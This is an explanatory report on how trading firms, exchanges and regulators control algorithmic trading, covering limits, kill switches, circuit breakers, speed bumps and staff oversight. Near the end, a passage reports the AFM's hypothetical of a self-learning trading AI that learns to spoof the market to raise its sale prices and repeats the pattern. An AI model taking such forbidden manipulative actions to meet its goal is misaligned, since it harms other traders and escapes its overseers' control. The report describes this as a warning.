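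In the US, SEC staff say that a broker may raise a credit or capital limit after it has blocked orders, if this is appropriate and the broker records its reasons. Raising a limit is riskier than making an exception for one trade, because the higher limit applies to every later order until somebody lowers it. FINRA has found firms that didn't require approval for changes during the day or make sure that temporary increases ended. It recommends that firms have a process for restoring the original limits and check any automatic reset. Firms can forget to reset a limit, as Citigroup did when it left a price threshold at its pandemic level for more than two years.

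### Small orders that add up

A program can cause a large loss without sending any large orders. The SEC describes a program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, so it would pass almost any limit on order size. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A capital limit of $10 million would stop it in less than two seconds.

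That works only if the limit covers all the firm's orders together. If the firm has ten gateways, each with its own $10 million limit, a fault that affects all of them could send out $100 million of orders. FINRA found that some firms relied too heavily on separate control systems and failed to add up a customer's messages across connections and venues.

The same problem arises when an algorithm splits a parent order into child orders. ESMA says firms should test the parent order as well as the child orders, and compare the running total of the child orders with the size of the parent. For a parent order of 10,000 shares split into child orders of 100, this control would block the 101st if the first 100 had all traded. Knight Capital's router had no control of this kind.

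A series of small orders can also move the price past a collar. Suppose each child order raises the price by 0.5%, and the firm compares each order with the latest price. Every order passes a 5% collar, but after 20 orders the price has risen by about 10.5%. FINRA recommends comparing the child orders with the price at the time of the first one. A 5% collar would then block the tenth order, because it would bring the total rise to about 5.1%.

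### What a kill switch does

A kill switch is for cases in which the tests fail or somebody notices a problem they don't cover. Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation requires firms to be able to immediately cancel "any or all" of their unexecuted orders on every venue they use. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without this information, a firm with one faulty program could stop it only by cancelling all its orders. Rule 15c3-5 doesn't mention a kill switch, although the CFTC lists kill switches among the tools that futures exchanges and traders have developed.

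The kill switch cancels waiting orders but can't undo trades. Suppose a faulty program has bought 30,000 shares at €10 and has orders waiting to buy another 5,000 and sell 2,000. After the switch cancels those orders, the firm still owns €300,000 of shares and will lose €9,000 if the price falls by 3%. Its sell orders are gone too, so somebody has to decide how to reduce the position. Some waiting orders may also trade before the cancellations reach the exchange.

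Pressing the switch can also increase a firm's risk if it interrupts a pair of trades meant to offset each other. For example, a program may have bought index futures but not yet sold the matching shares. If the firm cancels the share orders, it is left with futures that will lose money if the market falls.

Cancelling orders also doesn't stop the program that sends them. If the program is still running and connected, it can send new orders a moment later. Article 14 of the regulation separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and managing the orders and positions that remain. A firm that has lost its connection to the exchange can't send cancellations, so exchanges and brokers offer cancel-on-disconnect, a control on FIA's list that automatically removes a firm's waiting orders when the connection drops.

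Cancelling orders also removes liquidity. According to the FCA, algorithmic trading firms are a major source of liquidity in many of the most actively traded markets. A large firm that cancels all its orders while prices are falling can make the fall worse, as many firms did when they paused their programs in May 2010. Article 14 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. This is easier if the firm can withdraw only the faulty program's orders. But a firm that doesn't yet know which program is at fault may have to withdraw all its orders.

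## Does halting or slowing the whole market work?

A trading firm's limits apply only to its own orders, but an exchange can stop or delay everyone's. Halts of several minutes probably helped calm US share prices in March 2020. Halts in individual funds worked much less well in August 2015. Researchers disagree about whether an approaching halt makes people sell sooner. Some economists want exchanges to slow trading by a fraction of a second, which would probably make shares a little cheaper to trade but wouldn't give a person time to check anything.

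### Market-wide circuit breakers

US exchanges introduced halts for the whole stock market after the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A presidential task force concluded that the disorder had interrupted trading, and that planned interruptions would be better than chaotic ones. A similar interruption occurred in May 2010, when many firms paused their trading programs at once.

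The current thresholds are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, for example, they would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The exchanges' own review, the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), explains how a halt works:

1. Before trading starts, a central data system calculates the three levels.
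2. From 9:30 a.m., it receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with them.
3. If the index has fallen 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in every share. The options exchanges stop too.
4. After 15 minutes, the exchange where each share is listed reopens it with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.
5. A fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

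The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m.

The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times because it is hard to know where to set them. On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 4.54% in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. Prices dropped again after the market reopened at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later a second halt closed it for the day. SEC staff thought the thresholds were far too low, since the Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high to stop trading in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% in an afternoon. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m. under the rules. Only the futures market paused, for five seconds. The exchanges adopted the present thresholds in 2012.

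### Price bands for single shares

After the flash crash, US exchanges also introduced price bands, which limit how far a share's price can move within a few minutes. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the rules as they stood in 2015. Each share had a reference price, roughly its average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, large companies' shares could trade only within 5% of that price, and most smaller companies' shares within 10%. The bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes and last 25 minutes of the day, although the exchanges ended this doubling for some shares in February 2020.

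Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $100, so it can trade between $95 and $105. Heavy selling pushes the cheapest offer down to $95. If buyers don't take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, trading in the share stops everywhere for at least five minutes. Even without a pause, the band would have prevented the one-penny trades of May 2010.

Price bands don't stop a steady fall, because the reference price falls too. A share that loses 1% a minute stays only about 3% below its recent average, so it could lose 45% in an hour without triggering a pause.

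### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

The price bands had their hardest test on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015. Many of the securities affected were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares or other assets and trade on an exchange like a single share. The largest ETF, SPY, which follows the S&P 500, was 7.8% below Friday's close by 9:35 a.m. and back above its opening price five minutes later.

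Price swings caused 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these, 1,058 were in 327 ETFs and similar exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, and 220 were in other securities. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

Gerig and Murphy, who worked at the SEC, found that the halts came from a surge in trading combined with a shortage of waiting orders. The quarter of ETFs with the largest surges in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Those with the largest loss of waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of an SEC staff study, reports that in the opening minutes the total size of waiting orders for exchange-traded products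 near the current price was more than 90% below normal.

One reason for the shortage was probably that traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. A market maker normally compares an ETF's price with the prices of the shares the fund holds, but many of those prices were missing or out of date. This can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 also had extreme price swings, even though all the Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

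ICI, the trade association of US investment funds, noted that some halts began within a minute of trading starting or restarting. When a halt immediately followed a restart, the previous pause had evidently failed to steady the price. Pausing trading in a fund but not in the shares it holds, or the reverse, also breaks the link that arbitrageurs use to bring the two prices back together.

The market-wide circuit breaker worked as written but relied on out-of-date prices, and it never came into effect. The official S&P 500 fell only 5.2% at its lowest, even though the shares in SPY were worth 8% less than on Friday, because the index used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened on its home exchange. If the open half of an index is down 10% and the other half still counts at Friday's prices, the published fall is only 5%.

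### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% halt took effect four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The falls in this table are measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Start of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
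| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halting mechanism worked. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every company in the S&P 500 resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to stop its futures by hand, which took about a minute even though its staff were already on a conference call with the other exchanges when each halt began. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges also cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts had started.

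It is harder to judge whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group thought they did, because second-by-second price swings soon became smaller after trading resumed. In its conclusions, the group likened these swings to those in January, before the crisis, but its detailed analysis supports that comparison mainly for exchange-traded products. For most shares, the swings settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The group's members were also assessing their own system, since the group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from trading firms, a bank and an asset manager.

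*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in affected trading with changes in a control group. It reports larger price swings and wider spreads immediately after trading resumed, but also more trading and more buying of the hardest-hit shares. Overall, it concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. DerivSource published similar findings from the World Federation of Exchanges, another body with an interest in the answer: on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts.

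These findings make it likely that the halts did some good, but nobody can know how prices would have moved without them. Unlike a faulty program or a brief shortage of buyers, the pandemic was a real threat to companies' profits. A halt can give buyers time to return after an accident, but 15 minutes without trading does not remove a threat like that. Hui Chen, an economist at MIT, questioned whether the market had needed to stop so often during such a shock, according to MIT Sloan.

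### Does an approaching halt make people sell?

Chen and three other economists study the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell sooner and so make it more likely. For example, an investor may need to sell some shares within half an hour. Selling now would cost 0.5% of their value, because there are few buyers. If the market halts first, the investor expects to get 2% less when it reopens. With a 10% chance of a halt, waiting costs 0.2% on average, so it is better to wait. At 50%, it costs 1%, so it is better to sell now. That sale pushes the index down and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

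Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used a mathematical model to compare markets with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, the circuit breaker made prices swing much more as they approached the threshold, increased trading and made large falls more likely. It also lowered share prices in general, possibly because investors will pay less for shares they may be unable to sell in a crisis. The researchers say that market data support the model's predictions.

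The effect of a halt on investors depends on why they trade, according to an earlier abstract of the study, quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt does harm if it prevents people from passing risks to others who are better able to bear them, but it can do good if much of the trading is irrational speculation. An exchange that has to decide within a second can't tell which kind of trading it is stopping.

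The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07% and then recovered without reaching 7%. On the days when trading was halted, the index kept falling after the halt but never reached 13%, so the group argued that the index had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds.

This is weak evidence against the magnet effect. The index fell at least 6% on only five days that month, and on four of them the fall reached 7%. The halt of 16 March came one second after the opening, so anyone trading had almost no time to react to the threshold during the session. The group's point about falls after the halts also doesn't show whether people had sold early to avoid them. But serious bad news could have deepened the falls from 6% to 7% without any magnet effect.

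Markets with different rules provide stronger evidence. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examined the halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 and found that they failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to price swings. Individual investors dominate Chinese share trading, so the results may not apply to the US. But some people also blamed the US thresholds for the selling that followed the first halt in October 1997, because the next threshold was close and reaching it would end trading for the day. The present rules reduce that danger because the second halt lasts only 15 minutes and trading doesn't end for the day until the index has fallen 20%.

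Another possible improvement is to halt trading when price swings become too large, whatever the price level. This weakened the magnet effect in the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, probably because traders no longer had a fixed price to watch. Nobody has shown that it would work as well with real traders, who could learn to watch the size of the swings instead.

### The European rules

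The EU has no equivalent of the three US thresholds, and exchanges choose their own percentages. MiFID II requires them to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves significantly, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 26.5.2016* (2016).

In April 2025, ESMA sent the Commission a draft of more detailed rules. According to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies, New SI ITS*, exchanges would need trading halts, price collars or similar mechanisms, and would have to publish information about them. The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025) reports that exchanges would take into account how easily an instrument trades, its price level and its volatility. ESMA also recommends in the draft that they use statistical evidence, where possible, to decide when to change the settings.

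This flexibility could be useful. When Citigroup mistakenly sold $1.4 billion of shares in 2022, a broad European index fell just over 4%, so a market-wide threshold of 7% would not have stopped the sale. Narrower limits on the worst-hit shares might have stopped it, but exchanges would have to set them for each kind of share.

EU exchanges also have to monitor orders while the market is open. The rule, reproduced in the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, requires limits on how fast members can send messages, known as throttles. Exchanges must also watch for dangerous concentrations of orders, and their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem. A program that sends 10,000 messages a second could send 50,000 in those five seconds. A throttle of 500 a second would cut this to 2,500, even if nobody read the alert.

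### Racing to trade at an old price

Some proposals would slow trading every day instead of stopping it in a crisis. They aim to reduce latency arbitrage, which means trading at an out-of-date price before the trader who quoted it can change it.

Suppose a share is worth €10.005, and a market maker offers 300 shares at €10.01. An ordinary sale earns the market maker half a cent a share, or €1.50. Then index futures rise, and the share is worth €10.03. Several fast firms send orders to buy at €10.01 while the market maker tries to cancel its offer. If one of those orders arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains two cents a share, or €6, at the market maker's expense.

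The market maker needs four ordinary sales to recover that loss. If it loses one race for every ten ordinary sales, it has to charge other investors an extra 0.2 cents a share to cover the loss. Even if it matched its competitors' speed, its cancellation would arrive first only one time in ten against nine equally fast buyers.

Researchers long had trouble measuring these races because ordinary trading data record only the winner. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

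Shares in the FTSE 100, Britain's largest listed companies, each had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and together they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Each race was worth very little on average, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that latency arbitrage added about 0.005% to the cost of trading, or €5 on a trade of €100,000. They also calculated that ending it would reduce the market's cost of liquidity by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide.

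The evidence that races are frequent is strong, because the researchers could see the losing messages. The $5 billion estimate is much less certain, because it extends results from one exchange in 2015 to the whole world. It also doesn't measure how much firms spend on speed. In International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026), Ibikunle describes traders competing to buy former NATO sites for their radio masts, which can carry trading signals between cities. When one firm gains a tiny advantage, its rivals have to spend money to catch up, although investors gain little from the extra speed.

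### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. Its effect depends on which messages the exchange delays. In the example above, suppose the market maker's cancellation would arrive 10 millionths of a second after the buyer's order. If the exchange delays both by 300 millionths of a second, the buyer still wins. If it delays only the buyer's order, the cancellation arrives first.

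An exchange can also delay all incoming messages while it updates some waiting orders itself immediately. IEX, a US exchange, does this for orders whose prices automatically follow the best prices in the market. The delay gives IEX time to update these orders before a fast trader can trade with them at an old price.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change, called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, for example a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. Within each interval, an earlier order would have no advantage over a later one at the same price.

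Suppose the market maker's 300 shares are still on offer at €10.01 when their value rises to €10.03. Several firms want them, so they bid against each other and push the auction price close to €10.03. The market maker receives nearly the full value even if it didn't cancel the offer in time. Speed still matters at the end of an interval, but much less. If each interval lasts a tenth of a second, an advantage of 10 millionths of a second helps only when the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second, which happens about one time in 10,000.

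Batch auctions therefore remove most of the reason to race, while an equal delay for everyone removes none of it. But batch auctions would be harder to introduce, because shares trade on several exchanges. If only one exchange held auctions, traders could still race on the others, and investors who wanted to trade immediately might go there too. Programs that trade shares against futures would also have to wait for one price while the other kept moving.

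### What slower trading would cost

Fast trading can also benefit the market by narrowing spreads. A market maker that can change its prices quickly is less likely to trade at an outdated price, so it can offer a narrower spread. Ibikunle and colleagues found that only fast trading that supplies liquidity is associated with narrower spreads, so a good design would protect that kind without helping the kind that uses liquidity up. Their study compared levels of fast trading, not exchange designs, so it doesn't show that either speed bumps or batch auctions would achieve this.

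Delays can also favour some traders unfairly. If an exchange delays orders to buy or sell but not cancellations, market makers can display attractive prices and withdraw them when the market moves, while an investor's order is still waiting. The displayed prices would then be better than the ones investors could get. Slower investors would gain from narrower spreads only if market makers passed on their savings, which depends on how strongly they compete.

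Neither remedy would make human supervision possible. A speed bump of 300 millionths of a second is too short for a person to notice, and a tenth of a second is less than half the time a trader needs to press a stop button by reflex. Halts of five or 15 minutes give staff time to check whether prices are real and disconnect a faulty program, but only if they have some idea what to look for. Citigroup's trader found the mistaken order by chance after about ten minutes. Knight's technicians were still looking for the fault after 45 minutes. If the exchanges had stopped for 15 minutes and Knight had left its router connected, the unwanted orders would therefore have resumed with trading.

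## What is left for people to do at a trading firm, and how well do they do it?

People at a trading firm test and approve each program, release it in stages, watch it while it trades, investigate alerts and review the whole system every year. EU law requires all five tasks, and the UK has kept the same rules. Firms seem careful about releasing new programs, but their testing is uneven. Some compliance staff know too little about the programs to question them, and small teams can face very large numbers of alerts.

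The most detailed evidence comes from the FCA's August 2025 review of ten firms of various sizes that trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest annual self-assessment and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to examine some areas in more depth. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. But the FCA can learn more from documents and meetings about a firm's procedures than about how its staff behave in an emergency, and ten firms can't represent the whole industry.

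The EU-wide exercise of 2024 gave a less favourable picture. ESMA (2024) and national regulators sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of firms and found practices "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA's guidance followed in February 2026, nearly four years after the fall in Nordic share prices that prompted the exercise. The FCA's result may look better because the FCA chose only specialist trading firms, whose income depends on their programs.

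### Testing and approving a program

Before releasing or substantially updating a program, a firm must run conformance tests, which check that the exchange handles the program's orders as intended and that the program reads the exchange's data correctly. Most of the ten firms did this, and some ran many more tests than the exchange required.

Under Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, the firm must also test that the program does nothing unintended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in a stressed market. It must run these tests on systems separate from the ones it trades with, so that a mistake can't reach the market.

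Some firms test their trading programs on data from a past crisis, some on an invented scenario, and others on both. A replay uses real prices, but those prices can't respond to the program's trades. If a program sells 5,000 futures contracts during a replay of the 2010 flash crash, the recorded prices don't change, whereas in a real crash the sales might have pushed them much lower. An invented scenario can include that response, but somebody has to guess how large it would be.

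The FCA found that some firms put a lot of money and expertise into these simulations and quickly added data from each new crisis. At other firms, the tests were unsophisticated or didn't seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. Some firms considered the risk of market abuse mainly when reviewing trades afterwards, by which time a badly designed program could already have misled other traders.

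Firms that bought their programs relied on the supplier's tests, and some had a poor technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them. The regulation allows a firm to test in a supplier's environment but holds the firm responsible for the result. The supplier may not know which settings the firm will choose, and settings can matter as much as the code, as they did in the 2010 crash.

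A test also covers only what the firm includes in it. A test of Knight Capital's new code would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault was on the one server that never received the new code. To find the fault, someone also had to check the installation.

After testing, a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm has to record what each material change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. At some of the ten firms, compliance staff questioned developers closely about how a program would behave in the market. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some checked whether staff had wrongly classed important changes as minor. Others had no clear written definition of a material change, or gave their boards no information about new releases.

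If a senior manager must approve every change, including 50 small ones a week, they may stop reading them closely. The manager's time would probably be better spent approving only material changes, with a clear definition of "material" and regular checks of how staff apply it.

### Releasing it in stages

The FCA found that firms released programs slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many reviewed an established program just as closely when they moved it to a new market, even if it had run elsewhere for years.

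For example, a firm might let a new program trade only one company's shares, priced at €10 each, and hold at most 500 of them. The firm would then have at most €5,000 at risk, and a 10% fall in the price would cost it at most €500. If the program behaves as expected, the firm can raise the limit and let it trade other companies' shares.

Pilot trades, made in real conditions, are good at exposing common faults such as a misread data feed. Like random checks, they will probably miss rare ones. A pilot of 1,000 orders has only about a 1% chance of triggering a fault that affects one order in 100,000. A pilot run in a quiet week is also a poor guide to how the program will behave in a market crash, so the firm still needs its limits and live monitoring after the release is complete.

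A staged release helps only if each stage runs the new code. Knight installed its code over several days, but the orders that triggered the fault didn't arrive until the new scheme began. If the scheme had started with a few orders on one server at a time, Knight would have had a better chance of finding the faulty server before losing much money.

### Watching it live

While a firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of a program must watch it, and so must the risk management function or another control function that doesn't report to the trader and has the power to challenge them. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA says that the head of a trading desk isn't independent enough for the second role, and that an IT department can't fill it either because the department would lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

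A risk manager also watches the program because the trader may not want to stop it. A trader whose program is losing money may hope that the price will recover, and one whose program is making an unusual profit has little incentive to ask why. The risk manager is less likely to think this way, but probably knows less about the strategy and so may take longer to recognise a fault.

Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the law, need at least a general understanding of how the programs work and must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the details. They must be able at any time to use the kill switch or reach someone who can. A general understanding should be enough to ask, for instance, why a market-making program has stopped offering to sell, even if a developer has to find the answer. The FCA found that compliance staff at some of the ten firms had very strong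 technical knowledge, while those at others knew too little to challenge the trading effectively, and some had a weak understanding of the pre-trade controls.

Regulators and exchanges must also be able to reach the people monitoring the programs, and the firm has to test its emergency contacts periodically, including those for use outside trading hours. If an exchange notices a fault before the firm does, as happened with Citigroup in May 2021, it knows whom to call.

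### What a five-second alert can prevent

Article 16 requires the monitoring software to produce an alert within five seconds of the event. The program in the earlier example, which loses $10,000 a second, would lose up to $50,000 before the alert appeared. If an employee reads the alert immediately but needs five and a half minutes to decide and act, the loss can reach $3.35 million, compared with $3.9 million when the employee took a minute to notice the fault. If the employee had a standing instruction to stop the program first and investigate later, the loss would be about $350,000.

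An alert works best when the firm has already decided how to respond. ESMA expects firms to write down what they will do about problems such as pre-trade controls repeatedly blocking orders. Staff can respond to an alert by stopping one program from trading one share, for example, instead of withdrawing the whole firm from the market.

The regulation sets a five-second deadline for the software but no fixed deadline for staff, who must respond "in a timely manner" and act as soon as possible. A fixed deadline for staff would be hard to write because disconnecting a program that has misread a price is much simpler than withdrawing from several linked markets. Without one, a firm can meet the five-second standard and still take far too long to act, much as Citigroup did in 2022, when its alerts appeared within seconds and nobody responded to them.

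A five-second alert can't prevent harm that is over before the alert appears. The US price spikes described earlier all lasted less than 1.5 seconds. At Knight's average pace, its router would have completed about 7,500 trades and lost $850,000 in five seconds. If someone had disconnected it at that point, Knight would have avoided most of its loss of more than $460 million. To prevent harm within those five seconds, a firm has to rely on limits that block orders automatically.

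### Investigating alerts

Firms also need surveillance software that searches their trading for signs of market manipulation. Its alerts can arrive at the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process involves manual work. The software is meant to find misconduct after it has happened, so investigators have more time than the people who watch the programs live.

Suppose an alert flags a program that placed a large buy order, sold shares a moment later and then cancelled the buy order. This could be spoofing, or the program may have cancelled because index futures had just fallen. The investigator would replay the orders, check the futures price and look for the same sequence at other times. The regulation requires software that can replay trading in enough detail for this, and it requires the firm to compare the suspicious trades with its other relevant activity.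 If the evidence doesn't support the innocent explanation, staff report the trades to compliance, which decides whether to notify the exchange or the regulator.

The FCA found that most firms had clear procedures for passing on serious cases. Investigations often took longer where formal procedures were missing. At some firms, a few staff were responsible for a large volume of alerts, which made the false alarms discussed earlier a practical problem. The regulation requires enough skilled staff but doesn't specify how many alerts one person can reasonably handle.

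Some firms had a second person recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If staff close 1,000 alerts in a week, 20 of them wrongly, a sample of 50 would contain one wrongly closed alert on average, and the chance of it containing at least one is a little under two in three. The firm would miss most of the mistakes, but over several months it would get a reasonable estimate of how often its investigators are wrong. That estimate would be more useful than a count of closed alerts for deciding whether the team needs more people.

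### Reviewing the whole system each year

Once a year, the firm must review its programs, controls, approval procedures and emergency plans. Risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) audit it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies found.

The review includes stress tests at twice the firm's recent peak in messages and, separately, twice its highest trading volume. If the firm's busiest moment in the previous six months reached 20,000 messages a second, for example, its systems must cope with 40,000. ESMA considers the message test fairly straightforward. Testing the full process from creating an order to settling the trade is harder, so ESMA asks for reasonable assurance that the systems could handle the volume.

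Doubling the peak is a simple rule, but the test gets easier after six quiet months. In the 2010 crash, volume rose nearly tenfold for some firms that had switched to manual trading. Their usual volume was presumably below their six-month peak, so the comparison isn't exact, but a firm that expects to trade through a crash may need to test well beyond the legal minimum. The regulation requires firms to test their monitoring and controls as well as their trading programs. A program that can handle 40,000 messages is dangerous if its monitoring screen can handle only 25,000 and falls behind, as Knight's screen did.

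The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. Some firms hired external auditors and tracked their recommendations. But others left out whole parts of the regulation, such as those on outsourced IT and compliance training, or were slow to fix the problems they had found.

ESMA wants firms to assess themselves article by article. This would help prevent the kind of mistake Knight made in 2011, when staff reviewed the controls they had without asking which were missing. It would help less with a danger that no article mentions, so someone at each firm still has to think about how it could lose money.

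The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, planned to request validation reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026. The priorities in its notice, *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), include programs that the firm can explain and a consistent definition of a material change. The AFM no longer asks firms to cover business continuity and IT security in this review, because another EU law now deals with them.

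### Why approving every order doesn't avoid these duties

A firm might hope to avoid this work by having a trader authorise each order. The legal definition of algorithmic trading refers to "limited or no human intervention", so the firm could argue that the rules don't cover orders a trader has approved.

ESMA rejects that argument. In its view, the risk comes from the price, quantity and other terms that the program chose, and the trader's approval doesn't change the fact that the program chose them. The definition excludes systems that only process orders, and ESMA infers from this that trading falls outside the definition only when people decide all the terms themselves.

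ESMA's briefing counts a trader's approval of every order as only "limited" involvement. The briefing isn't binding, and someone could fairly object that such a trader is doing more than that, but there is a strong practical case for ESMA's reading. Without it, a firm could avoid testing and monitoring a program by adding an "approve" button. Employees who press such a button all day often stop checking. At Citigroup, a trader approved $196 billion of orders that software had calculated from one mistyped number.

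Human involvement reduces the duties in one case, where a program only decides what to buy or sell and people carry out the orders by non-automated means. Such a program is exempt from the testing requirements. A person who handles each order this way has more opportunity to notice an odd price or quantity than one who only clicks "approve", but the firm still depends on that person's attention.

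### Programs that learn

Approval before release relies on the program staying much the same afterwards. A self-learning program changes its own settings in response to results, so the version that is trading may differ from the one the firm tested.

ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a program's usual order is 400 shares, and every Friday it recalibrates itself and raises that size by 2%. The firm retests the program whenever a change is larger than 10%. If the firm compares each version with the previous Friday's, it will never retest, even though the usual order will reach about 670 shares after half a year. Comparing each version with the last one tested would lead to a retest after five weeks.

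Order size is easy to compare, but a learning program may have thousands of settings that mean little individually. The firm can instead run the old and new versions on the same market data and compare their orders. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting a program whenever they retrain it. Retesting is practical for a program that learns once a month. A program that learns continuously will have changed again before the test ends, so the firm would need to freeze it between tests or limit how far it can differ from the tested version.

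The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) also discusses programs that learn to break the law. Suppose a program is designed to sell 1,000 shares at the highest price it can get, and the best bid is €10.00. It places an order to buy 20,000 shares at €9.99. Other programs respond to the apparent demand by raising their bids to €10.02. The program sells its shares for €20 more than it would have received at €10.00, then cancels its buy order. This is spoofing. The program has learned only that the sequence increases its proceeds, and it will repeat the sequence unless something prevents it.

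A firm can penalise such behaviour during training, but the AFM warns that this may not remove it completely and that later training can weaken the safeguard. It wants firms to record each version, retraining, change of aim and human intervention. Its report is exploratory, and the spoofing program is an illustration, not a case from a real market.

*AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), takes a calmer view of current practice. The FMSB is an industry body, and the review draws on discussions with its members.

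According to the FMSB, firms mostly use AI for small parts of larger trading systems, such as forecasting prices or trading volume. Conventional limits still apply before the AI's output reaches the market, and people can intervene. The FMSB's members use these systems and benefit from its conclusion that AI in trading doesn't clearly need separate rules, but the AFM agrees that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread.

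Use of AI is growing, though. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) found that 53% of 323 institutions used AI or intended to within a year, with up to 75% doing so among large managers and firms that trade with their own money. Those trading firms also use it to forecast prices and improve their strategies. A firm that uses AI only to summarise documents counts the same in these figures as one that trades with it.

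The regulators and the FMSB disagree about how well people need to understand these programs. ESMA and the AFM expect firms to be able to explain them. The FMSB thinks explanations of complex models will reach practical limits, and firms should concentrate on monitoring the models' output. If a model predicts that a share will rise to €10.03, staff can later check whether it did without knowing how the model made the prediction.

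That works well for forecasts, which can be checked against a correct answer, but less well for the spoofing program, whose results would look excellent to anyone who measured only its sale prices. The FMSB recognises this problem in a hypothetical case about self-learning market makers, and calls for independent controls that detect prohibited trading patterns. These controls can find only the patterns that somebody has described, so a firm that can't explain a program has good reason to give it less freedom.

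### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight of trading?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to ESMA, trading algorithms that use AI are not currently on the list of high-risk uses, so the requirement doesn't apply to them. The list is reviewed every year, and trading could be added. A trading system that interacts directly with people may have to meet the Act's separate transparency rules.

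For now, the duty to supervise trading programs comes from MiFID II and the European Commission's regulation. Neither mentions AI specifically, but they apply whether or not a program uses it. They set out who must watch the programs and how quickly alerts must arrive, so trading firms still have plenty of supervision to carry out despite the gap in the AI Act.

### Who is responsible when nobody saw the decision?

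A trading firm is responsible for the orders its programs place, even if no employee saw them and another company wrote the software. ESMA says a firm can't transfer this responsibility by contract. The firm must also be able to suspend a supplier's program without the supplier's consent. If one firm's program generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm must follow the algorithmic trading rules, and so must the first firm if both trade algorithmically.

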